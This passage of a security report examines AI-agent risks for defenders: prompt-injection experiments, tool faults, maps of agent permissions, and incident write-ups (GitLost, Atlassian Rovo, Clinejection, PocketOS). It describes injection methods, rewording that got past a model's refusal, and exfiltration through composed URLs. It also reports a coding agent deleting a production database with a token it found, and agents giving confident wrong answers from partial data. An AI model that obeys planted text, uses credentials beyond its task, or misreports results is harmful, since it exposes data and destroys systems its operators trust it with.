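| Fourth tool | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth tool | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Most of the decline occurred because agents never reached the text. For example, when asked about the week's meetings, the agent read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that contained the instruction. No scenario needed a fourth or fifth tool call, so the zeros at those positions are little evidence about longer tasks. Among runs that did reach the text, the share in which the agent obeyed it also fell from 67% to 29% over the first three positions, but the second and third positions had only seven runs each, so the difference could be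 due to chance.

Rashidi suggests cleaning the first tool result, since two-thirds of the successful attacks came through it, but that rule would work poorly for a company whose agent always needs several results. The attacks that succeeded through the second result were mostly in files the agent had to open to complete the task. The support agent reads the ticket first, but it also opens the customer's record in nearly every run, so text planted in the name field will usually reach it. It reads comments in a code repository only when it investigates a bug. The source inventory should therefore record how often the agent reads each source, rather than the order in which it reads them.

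The wording of the planted text also made a difference. With the text at the first position, Rashidi compared four framings.

| Framing | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent has been assigned a new role | 15 |
| An official or urgent order | 12 |
| A step that would help the user | 11 |
| A plain request | 5 |

Rashidi compared each of the other three framings with the official order and found no statistically significant difference, although the plain request came close (p = 0.054). Rashidi did not compare the new role with the plain request, but the same test (Fisher's exact test) gives p ≈ 0.004 for 15 successes against 5. The framing therefore probably matters, but 20 runs per framing are too few to rank all four.

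The turn budget, which limits how many rounds the agent may take, had almost no effect on the attack's success rate. At the first position, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs with a limit of three turns, 60% with five and 65% with seven, a difference of one run. At the second and third positions, the rates were 20% and 10% under every limit. A successful attack often needed only two tool calls, one to read the text and one to obey it, so a limit high enough for ordinary work also allows the attack.

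Rashidi repeated the position test with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded. With the text at the first position, the model called no tools in 9 of 20 runs, so the instruction never reached it. It ignored the instruction in the other 11. Even with no successes in those 11 runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence.

### Faults without an attacker

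A wrong result from a tool can lead to a wrong action in the same way. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests whether agents notice such faults and change their plans. It has 400 tasks, each with a clean version and four faulty ones. A faulty tool returns either an error message or output that has the right format but a wrong meaning, such as a negative stock count. The fault is either temporary and fixed by repeating the call, or permanent.

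Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. Wrong output lowered both rates far more than error messages did. Zhu and colleagues also ran the tasks that had faults with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures and described ways to recover.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
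| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong output, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong output, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.8% of the tasks in which a tool temporarily returned wrong output, although a second call would have returned the right answer. The models usually passed the bad value on to the next tool. Even with the warning, the nine models tested had recovery rates that averaged 37 percentage points lower for wrong output than for error messages.

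Bigger models may not solve this. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size came with an 18-point gain in completing clean tasks but only a 5-point gain in recovering from faults. The trend is rough, since it comes from only six models by several developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. But a negative stock count is easier to spot than an outdated $20 price, because no shop can have minus four lamps, while $20 is a plausible price.

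### Partial data and refusals

A tool that returns only part of the data can do more damage than one that returns none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Over 2,100 runs, the study introduced nine types of fault, including timeouts, refused permissions, malformed output and truncated results.

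| Model | Confident wrong answer | Correct answer | Reported failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Kaynar and colleagues call the confident wrong answers fabrications, which is a little harsh because some were correct sums of incomplete lists. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750 because it had received a truncated file with only half the rows.

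Truncated results led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for refused permissions. The true effect of truncation is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with truncation, the fault changed nothing, for example when the result had only one row.

These two faults usually affected different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran another test in which the faulty call stayed the same and only its output varied. Fabrications occurred in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a refusal. The agents answered correctly in 42.0% of runs with partial data and 60.5% with a refusal.

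When a call is refused, the agent can see that something is missing and has no number to use by mistake. A truncated result, however, comes back as a successful call with real numbers in it. In 91% of runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. Repeating the call would not have fixed the data in their experiment, but the agent could have looked for another source or reported the gap.

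Remedies that relied on detecting an error did little for truncated data. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication after a refused permission from 15% to 6%, but after truncation the rate went from 38% to 40%. A second model that supervised the agent lowered fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8%, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for truncated results. It started reviewing steps only after an error had appeared, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated results. Its final check looked for numbers that matched no tool output, so it could miss a sum of half the rows, which matches the rows the agent received.

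Fabrication after truncation rose from 38% to 52% when the researchers stopped the models from reasoning in writing before each action.

After a refused permission, agents answered correctly in only 6.6% of runs and reported failure in 78.1%. When an agent at the support desk reports failure, an employee has to take over the ticket. Suppose instead that a customer asks for a refund of all duplicate charges, and the billing tool returns the latest 10 of 24 payments without indicating that there are more. The agent refunds the one duplicate it can see, misses two others and closes the ticket. If the tool also returned the total number of payments, the agent could notice that some were missing.

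Visible errors can also mislead an agent that writes data. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout doesn't prove a write failed. If the support agent issues a $20 credit, gets a timeout and tries again, the customer may receive $40. Woo and colleagues also found that repeating an error message in a new user turn, with advice on what to do next, helped open models recover from explicit errors on ToolMaze. They measured no gain on another test that mixed visible failures with silent corruption.

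### Outdated documents

As with a truncated result, a search that returns an outdated document succeeds, and the text looks normal. Searching again returns the same page. Age alone is a weak sign of error, because a seven-year-old page about password rules may still be correct while last month's price list is wrong.

The Amazon outage involving an outdated wiki page followed this route. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The company said it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

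Amazon has an interest in that explanation, but it isn't wrong, because the harm needed both the bad advice and systems that let one mistake affect so much. The old page might have done less damage if the engineer had read it directly, since a page may show the date of its last edit and advice inferred from it can omit that date.

The size of the damage is unclear. Fortune's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Neither Amazon nor Fortune links the wiki advice to that failure.

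### Whether errors compound

If each step in a long run has the same independent chance of an unnoticed error, the chance of an error-free run falls exponentially toward zero as the number of steps grows. With a 5% chance per step, the chance of at least one error over 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This calculation is the usual argument for the common claim that errors compound exponentially, but the expected number of errors grows only linearly.

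| Steps | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the total distortion over a run rather than the chance of at least one error. It gives each response a distortion score from 0 to 1, based on missing or wrong facts and on how far its meaning strays from the correct answer, and adds up the scores. This total grows at most linearly because no step can add more than 1. That result is consistent with the 64%. If every error in the table scored 1, the expected distortion after 20 steps would be 1, and the chance of at least one error would still be 64%.

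Their theorem limits how far a single run can exceed the average. For a run of T tool calls with total distortion D(T), the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

D(T) − E[D(T)] < (1 + C) × √(2T × ln(1/η)), where C = α/(1 − βB)

Here E[D(T)] is the expected total, β is the share of a response's influence that carries over from one step to the next, and B is the largest number of later queries that one response can directly affect. The constant α, at most 1, sets the strength of that influence. If βB is below 1, the effects of a response on later steps shrink quickly enough to add up to no more than C. The response's own score is at most 1, so one response can shift the expected total by at most 1 + C. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result about sums with bounded steps, then gives the square root.

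This guarantee is too loose to be useful for short runs. Fan and colleagues measured a distortion of about 0.5 per step, which gives an expected total of about 10 after 20 steps. The maximum possible is 20. Even if steps had no influence on each other (C = 0), the theorem's 95% limit would be about 21, which is above the maximum. At that rate, the limit falls below the maximum only after about 24 steps. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and B = 1, this takes about 450 steps.

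The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Distortion accumulated at a steady rate in three small models, some of which were tested in chains of up to 60 calls. But the tools only read stored answers, and the researchers set how often one question built on an earlier answer. The tests therefore don't show whether influence fades in the same way when an agent chooses its own actions.

The 64% figure also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which mistakes already in the context lead to more mistakes. It estimates from a manual reading of failed runs on three agent benchmarks that something similar occurred in 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, though it cautions that judging individual steps is subjective. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites contrary evidence that a model's error rate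 can fall at some points in a text, which wouldn't be expected if errors accumulated steadily.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It finds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong. For the support agent, an average of one error per 20-step run could mean that 64% of runs contain an error, if errors are independent, or that 5% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest are clean. In the second case, the company would have far fewer damaged tickets, but each would need much more repair.

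Neither calculation fits an agent that writes to the records it relies on. Fan and colleagues assume that old errors lose influence and that consulting an authoritative source, about every nine calls in their example, resets the chain. But once the support agent writes the wrong plan, Saver, into the customer's record, the error doesn't fade. The agent would also check itself against that record, so the check would return its own mistake. If the agent then uses the record for a credit, a reply and a renewal notice, B is 3 and the theorem requires β to be below one-third, but the wrong plan carries over in full.

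Without those assumptions, the theorem gives no guarantee, but errors won't necessarily grow exponentially. In the Saver example, one wrong value causes a fixed number of further mistakes. Checking the plan against a price list that the agent cannot edit would stop the error from spreading. The distortion score is also a poor measure of harm, since a wrong $5 credit and a wrongly deleted account can each add at most 1.

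## Mapping what the agent can read and write across connected systems

A wrong action can harm only what the agent can reach. The outdated Saver page led to damaged customer records because the support agent could edit them. With read-only access, the agent would have sent customers a wrong reply but left their plans unchanged. To find out what a bad input could affect, a company has to establish whose identity the agent uses, list everything it can read and write under that identity, and connect the entries in a graph.

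### Whose identity the agent uses

When an agent requests a record from a database, the database checks the permissions of the account used for the request. The account may belong to the person using the agent or to the person who built the agent. It may also be a service account, which exists for a program rather than a person.

The account an agent uses can greatly change its reach. Suppose a new support employee can open 200 customer records and uses an agent built by a database administrator who can open all 50,000. Planted text can expose at most 200 records if the agent uses the employee's account, but all 50,000 if it uses the administrator's. With the administrator's account, the employee can also ask the agent for records that the company never meant them to see.

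Surapani and colleagues describe authority as passing from the user to the company that deploys the agent, then to the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tool. In a well-built system, each passes on the same rights or fewer. The administrator's account breaks this rule because the employee's request gains access to 49,800 records on its way to the database. A valid credential shows only which account is calling, so Surapani and colleagues also ask whose authority a tool call uses, for what task, and who delegated it.

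Some agents start automatically. The support agent runs whenever a ticket arrives. The customer who filed it has no database account the agent could use, so the company gave the agent a service account. Such an account can have narrower access than any employee's, but only if somebody works out what the agent needs.

An agent can also run under a person's identity without anyone intending it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an employee can create a personal access token from their own account and store it for an agent to use. In *Using at Scale in Organizations*, GitHub prefers GitHub Apps, which have their own identity and finer control over permissions.

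### Builder credentials in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the person who builds an agent (the "maker") can connect a tool to another service with their own credentials or have each user sign in. Microsoft warns that if the tool uses the maker's credentials, a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account allows.

Accounts differ on which option is the default. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says the default is the maker's credentials. An employee with few rights can then use the maker's access by messaging the agent in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Microsoft's documentation states only that both options are enabled by default, so a maker may choose either. In a support thread on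 Microsoft's site, Duffy (2026) reported having to select maker-provided credentials manually for a tool that read data from ServiceNow, a workplace software service.

The default may therefore depend on the tool or on when the maker added it, so a company has to check the setting for each tool. BeyondTrust sells software for managing this kind of access, which gives it an interest in calling the problem widespread, but Microsoft's warning confirms how the problem arises.

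Administrators can forbid maker credentials. Microsoft scheduled the general release of this control for August 25, 2026, and left it off by default, according to a company notice that itelio reposted. When an administrator turns it on for an environment (a group of agents and data with shared settings), every tool of every agent there immediately switches to user credentials. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because nobody is there to sign in. A company that also has agents people chat with could keep the two kinds in separate environments and apply the rule only to the chat agents.

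User credentials limit what an agent can access when it follows planted instructions, but they don't stop it from following them. Microsoft recommends user credentials for agents that retrieve data only the user has access to, which may be the data an attacker wants.

### From a list to a graph

For each tool, the company records what the tool returns, what it changes and who can see the result. The last is easy to forget because permission settings rarely include it.

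| Tool | What it returns | What it changes | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | All tickets | Adds replies | The person who filed the ticket |
| Repositories | Contents of 40 private repositories | Opens pull requests | 60 developers |
| Wiki | Wiki pages | Edits pages | 300 employees |
| Customer database | 50,000 customer records | Edits plans, credits and notes | Support staff |
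| Web | Public pages | Nothing listed | The owner of each website, who sees the address requested |

The answers depend on details of the software. If the customer profile page displayed a field that the agent could edit, the customer database would also be a channel visible to outsiders. In this example, the page shows only a customer's name and address, which the agent cannot change.

To draw the graph, the company puts the agent in the middle, with an arrow to the agent from every system it reads and an arrow from the agent to everything it can affect. The ticket queue, repositories, wiki and customer database each get arrows in both directions. If the agent can call other agents, the graph also includes their arrows.

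A stranger's text can reach the agent through any system it reads and then cause harm in any system it can write to. The graph therefore shows a path from the ticket queue to the customer database, although nobody connected those two systems. Anyone who can file a ticket has a possible route to 50,000 customer records.

A company that approves tools one at a time will miss leak paths that depend on a combination of tools. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve one tool that reads private code and another that posts public comments, since neither can leak the code on its own, but an agent with both could read the code and post it in a public comment.

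In May 2025, Willison described an early case involving GitHub's own MCP server, the package that connects agents to the site, which met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta by itself. In the demonstration he discussed, a user asked an agent to look at the issues in a repository, and the agent opened a pull request that exposed the names of the user's private repositories.

Microsoft (2026) now advises treating any AI workflow that processes untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to any of the following: secrets, file-reading tools or external communication channels. This rule covers more agents than the lethal trifecta does. It would include an agent that can read files but has no obvious way to send them out, which is sensible because people often overlook ways that data can leave.

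### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a task in plain language, which an AI agent then carries out when something happens in a repository. It entered public preview in June 2026. The following month, Levi's *GitLost* described how researchers at the security company Noma had made one of these agents publish a private file.

The workflow started whenever an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body, could read other repositories in the organization, including private ones, and could reply with a comment. In a public repository, the researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent read the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment.

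This was a demonstration on Noma's own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), so no other organization's data leaked. A README is rarely the most sensitive file in a repository, but GitHub's permission to read a repository's contents also covers the code, so the agent could probably have posted that too.

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights put more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. GitHub's documentation from May 2026 partly supports both views. By default, the agent could read only its own repository and public ones, so somebody had to supply a token before it could read other private repositories. But the setting that limits which repositories the agent may read defaulted to everything the token could open. If a team wanted the agent to read one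 of its 40 private repositories and supplied a token that covered them all, a stranger's issue could lead the agent to any of the 40 unless the team also changed the setting.

The product's safeguards didn't cover this route. GitHub (2026) describes the agents as running with read-only permissions by default, but a separate process can validate their output and publish it for them. An agent that can have a comment posted this way can in effect write publicly, even if its own account is read-only. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, lists public issues, pull requests and comments as places where a manipulated agent could put secrets. The first safeguard it describes is a container with restricted internet access, which doesn't stop an agent from putting secrets in a comment the workflow is supposed to post.

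The model behind the agent refused the planted instruction at first. Noma then tried variations, as an attacker could have, and a small change in wording made the agent comply.

GitHub's public response was limited at first. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not reply to questions from the news site The Register and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for GitHub's documentation. Noma had told GitHub about the problem and published with GitHub's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

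On July 13, a week after Noma's report, GitHub released version 0.82.9 of the software. The release notes, collected in GitHub's *v0.82.12*, list a fix to the command-line proxy, which is one way agents read from GitHub. The corrected default blocks access to private repositories when an agent works in a public one. The same version lets teams explicitly allow data to flow from private to public repositories. In September, version 0.88.4 began generating data-flow policies for workflows that sign in through a GitHub App, according to GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026).

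None of these notes mentions GitLost. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the code change behind the new option, added a way to opt out of the restrictions. It uses settings that a GitHub specification had already defined, so some of the design probably predates Noma's article. But GitHub knew about the attack before the article appeared, so this doesn't rule out a connection.

If the new default works as described, it removes the leak path even when the model follows the planted text. This is better protection than relying on the model to refuse, because rewording the planted text can defeat a refusal. However, teams can opt out of the default, and those on older versions may not have it. Teams that test their own workflows should file the test issue from an account with no role in the organization, because GitHub also filters content in public repositories by trust level, and a colleague's issue may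 pass a filter that would block a stranger's.

### Atlassian Rovo

Opening a web page can be a write as well as a read, though less obviously than posting a public comment. To fetch a page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the server usually logs that address. An agent that can compose an address can put private text in it, and the text reaches the server even if the server returns nothing useful.

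Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for products such as Jira, which manages tickets, and Confluence, which stores company documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on Rovo. A user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to an address on the attacker's website, and opened that address. The attacker could then read the tickets and documents in the website's log. When the user returned to the chat, it showed only the suggested ticket changes.

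The attack worked even when the organization had switched off web search. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web, but Rovo could still open web addresses, and nothing checked whether it had composed the address itself. An administrator who relied on the setting would have drawn a graph with no arrow from Rovo to the outside world. PromptArmor is the only source for this finding.

PromptArmor also pointed out that Rovo displays images whose addresses appear in its answers. This could be a second channel, but PromptArmor did not demonstrate a complete attack through it.

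PromptArmor called the theft "zero-click", which makes the attack sound broader than it was. Nobody had to approve the step that sent the data out, but The Hacker News objected that the user still had to upload the document and make a request. The difference matters less for a company that lets Rovo read support tickets, because PromptArmor lists those as another possible source of planted text, and an outsider can file one without help.

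PromptArmor also wrote about data leaking "across an Atlassian tenant", meaning a customer organization's whole account. But Rovo works with the signed-in user's permissions, so the attack could reach only what that user could open in Atlassian's products and any connected apps. That might be one project for a new employee or nearly everything for an administrator.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23, 2026, and received a case number two days later. It followed up in June and July, heard nothing more, and published on August 5, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News had found no confirmed fix by August 8. On July 8, Atlassian fixed a separate flaw, found by the security company Varonis, in which a single click on a prepared link gave Rovo an attacker's instructions. In their disclosures, neither company said whether the July fix also affected the uploaded-document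 attack, and neither reported that anyone had used these techniques against a real organization.

A company that uses Rovo can check its own installation by turning web search off and asking Rovo to open a harmless address on a server the company controls. If the request appears in the server's log, the agent still has a way to send data out, and the company should add that path to the graph.

Administrators can block Rovo for individual apps, but if a site runs several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat remain available until they block Rovo for all of them.

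An attacker can use a tool that opens web pages to extract data if the agent writes the address, since many web servers accept addresses several thousand characters long. If the tool accepts only a short list of addresses that the company has chosen, the agent has almost no room to include data.

### Counting leak paths

A leak path joins one private source to one outside-visible channel that the agent can use in the same run, so the number of paths is the number of sources times the number of channels. The support agent has three private sources (the code repositories, the internal wiki and the customer database) and two outside-visible channels (ticket replies and the addresses of its web requests, which it composes itself). That makes six leak paths. The agent's settings list only ticket replies, which would give three, because the company had marked the web tool as writing nothing.

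| Private sources | Outside-visible channels | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories, wiki, customer database | Ticket replies | 3 |
| The same three | Ticket replies, web requests | 6 |
| The same three | Ticket replies, web requests, images in replies | 9 |
| The same three and old tickets | Ticket replies, web requests | 8 |

The company's help desk displays replies as plain text, so images are not a channel here. Leaving out old tickets is harder to defend, because the agent can read every customer's tickets and a reply could reveal one customer's complaint to another. The example treats the ticket queue only as the place where planted text enters. A stricter count would include old tickets as private data and come to eight. The count of six used here covers only the company's main stores of private data.

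The multiplication also shows how many leak paths a new connection would add, before anyone makes it. If the company connected the agent to its payroll system, it would add one private source and therefore two leak paths. A tool for posting in a public forum would add one channel and therefore three leak paths, though a reviewer who looked at either tool alone would see only one new permission.

Counts of leak paths shouldn't be compared between companies, because the total depends on how each company divides its data. The support agent's 40 repositories count as one source. If the company counted each repository separately, it would have 42 private sources and 84 leak paths, but the danger would be the same. The count is useful for tracking one agent over time, as long as the company keeps using the same units.

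The count also doesn't measure how much data a path can carry. Suppose a customer record takes 400 characters and a web address can hold 8,000. One request could carry 20 records, so sending all 50,000 records would take 2,500 requests. An attacker might manage that over many runs, but someone watching the web traffic would have many chances to notice. If the attacker wanted only a password from the wiki, one request would be enough.

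### Weighing what the agent can expose, change or delete

Leak paths cover only disclosure. To find harmful changes and deletions, the company goes through the outgoing arrows again and asks what the worst use of each tool would be. The support agent can erase a note by replacing it with a blank, even though none of its tools has "delete" in its name, and the old text is lost unless the database keeps earlier versions.

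The company then estimates the loss from each kind of harm by multiplying the number of items the agent can reach by a cost per item. The cost depends on how sensitive the item is and whether the company can reverse the harm. The figures below are invented.

| Harm | Items within reach | Sensitivity | Reversible? | Cost per item | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records disclosed | 50,000 | High | No | $20 | $1,000,000 |
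| Customer records changed or blanked | 50,000 | High | Partly, from nightly backups | $4 | $200,000 |
| Source code disclosed | 40 repositories | High | No | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Wiki pages disclosed | 2,000 | Medium | No | $25 | $50,000 |
| Wiki pages changed or blanked | 2,000 | Medium | Yes, from page history | $5 | $10,000 |
| False replies sent | 500 open tickets | Medium | No, but staff can send corrections | $10 | $5,000 |
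| Harmful pull requests opened | 40 repositories | High | Yes, if a reviewer rejects them | $100 | $4,000 |

The costs per item are the least reliable figures in the table and are mainly useful for ranking the harms. Disclosure of customer records ranks first unless a leaked record costs less than $4, so the company can decide what to protect first without settling on $20. The pull-request figure relies on a reviewer catching every harmful change. If one reached customers, the loss could be many times higher.

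How easily damage can be reversed depends on how soon someone notices it, as well as on backups. If an attacker blanks all 50,000 records in an afternoon, staff will notice, and the previous night's backup will restore nearly everything. If the agent changes eight records a day for a month before anyone notices, restoring an old backup would also undo a month of legitimate changes. Someone would have to check the records one by one, which might cost more than $4 per record.

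The table supplies the missing part of the expected-loss formula. An attacker who planted text in a ticket could in principle cause every harm listed, so the largest loss from the ticket queue is the sum of the last column, about $1.47 million. The Saver page in the wiki damaged 240 records before an employee corrected it, a loss of $960 at $4 per record.

The $1.47 million ceiling also covers only the access on the company's list. A password saved on a wiki page, for example, could give the agent access to systems that the graph doesn't show.

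## Finding access that the permission list does not show

An agent's declared permissions are the ones listed in its settings. Its effective permissions are everything it can do, including changes it can make through storage it shares with other programs and actions it can take with credentials it finds. A company that maps an agent's reach from its settings alone will underestimate the damage a bad input can do.

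### Where the extra access comes from

If an agent can write to a shared folder or cache, and another program later runs or trusts a file there, text that corrupts the agent can end up controlling the other program, with that program's rights. To check for this, the company lists every place the agent's process can write to, then finds out which other programs read from each place and which credentials those programs hold. A configuration file may not mention storage that a platform provides automatically, so it is safer for staff to test by saving a harmless marker file from the agent's account and seeing which other programs pick it up.

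Credentials turn up in scripts, old tickets, wiki pages and configuration files. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding agent that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that running programs can see) and leaked live passwords. Checking for this kind of access means searching everything the agent can read, while logged in as the agent rather than as an administrator, and testing which credentials still work. A working credential matters even if the agent has no tool that can use it, because the agent could pass it to an outsider who can.

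Many of these credentials are tokens, strings of characters that a program uses instead of a username and password. People usually name a token after its intended purpose, but it may allow much more. The company should check the token's scope with the service that issued it, then use the token in a disposable test environment to attempt something outside that purpose. If a token meant for managing web domains can delete a test database, it can probably delete a real one.

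Backups are often stored in the same account as the data they protect, or even on the same disk, so one command can delete both. To check for this, a tester can try to delete a test database and its backups with the agent's own credentials, then see whether anything is left to restore. The agent's credentials should not give it access to the backups, even if it has no reason to delete them.

### Clinejection

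Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a second agent to their GitHub repository to sort incoming issues. This triage agent used a Claude model and started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. Its tools included a shell, which can run any command. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that this setup was equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

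The triage job's declared permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only secret it held directly was the key for the Claude model.

However, the jobs in a GitHub repository share a cache, which stores files from earlier runs to save time. A job can use this cache even if the cache doesn't appear in its configuration. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version of the software, loaded program files from the same cache. It also held credentials for publishing to npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and to two marketplaces for code-editor extensions. Anyone who controlled the triage agent could therefore plant a file in the cache and steal the credentials when the nightly job ran it. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cached file, but in November 2025 it began clearing old files more quickly, which gave attackers a practical way to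 replace them.

Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also publish official ones. Both marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single product, and on npm Cline used one package for its nightly and official versions. Cline pointed out that official releases required a maintainer's approval, but that approval applied only to Cline's own release process, so somebody with a token could publish without it.

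The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out this chain and reported it to Cline (*Clinejection*, 2026). The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others.

| Stage | What Khan showed | What Cline confirmed | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the triage agent run a command | It worked in a copy of the repository | The configuration allowed it | That someone did this to Cline |
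| The triage job replaces cached files | The jobs shared a cache, and nightly runs had failed suspiciously | The jobs shared a cache | How the intruder got in |
| The nightly job gives up its credentials | The job loaded cached files and held the credentials | The same, and that someone had obtained the npm token | That the token leaked by this route |
| Someone publishes an unauthorized package | Nothing of his own | It happened on February 17, 2026, with the exposed token | Who did it |

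Khan carried out only the first stage himself. Using his own key for the model, he found that the agent ran the planted command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reconstructed the later stages from Cline's configuration files and his earlier research on GitHub's cache.

He also noticed that several nightly runs had failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way that matched a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks. Someone had apparently tampered with Cline's cache before he published his findings. He says it is unclear how they got in, but he considers the triage agent the most obvious route. On February 10, an anonymous sender told him that they had working Cline credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces.

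Later accounts often omit this uncertainty. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog post that presents the planted issue title as an established fact. A planted title is the most likely explanation, because the route was open for 50 days and the tools for using it were public, but neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that an attacker used.

The "4,000 machines" in that headline are also downloads. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report from the security company StepSecurity, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. One machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems also download packages, so the number of affected developers may be much lower.

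The package was available for about eight hours. It matched the previous version except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline calls this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, while Likhith calls it dangerous because OpenClaw keeps running in the background with access to files and the command line. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but it probably didn't apply because the package installed the latest version. Even if OpenClaw isn't malware, installing a powerful agent without the owner's consent gives a later attacker something to take over.

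The small number of downloads is a poor measure of how far the credentials reached. Cline had recently announced 5 million installs, and an attacker with the marketplace tokens could have sent an update to people who used its editor extension. Cline checked every extension release from the period and found no unauthorized ones.

### The token that stayed active

Khan reported the problem on January 1, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up three times over the next few weeks and received only an automatic ticket number. Cline acted only after he published his findings on February 9. It removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its publishing credentials.

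The replacement worked for both marketplaces, but for npm, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked an npm page that listed the organization's tokens, and it showed none, even though the exposed token was still active. Cline told Khan on February 11 that it had revoked all earlier tokens, but someone used the exposed one six days later.

Cline's staff looked at a summary and never tried the credential, which is the same kind of mistake as relying on a permission list. Cline now tests each credential after revoking it. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and a specific automated job now authorizes every release.

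According to Likhith, official npm releases already used that method. If so, the exposed token was a leftover that npm still accepted. The unauthorized release came from an ordinary user account instead, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took nearly eight more hours to publish a clean version and revoke the token.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that the company's customers relied on, even though nobody had planted anything for the agent to read.

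In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes what happened when an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests its software. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Railway also accepted it for deletion, and a single request removed the production volume and its backups within nine seconds.

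Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same sequence but differs on the tokens and backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and that customers couldn't restrict it. But Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, and a customer can restrict a project token to one environment. PocketOS had used the broadest kind, which covered its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup steps didn't make the choice clear.

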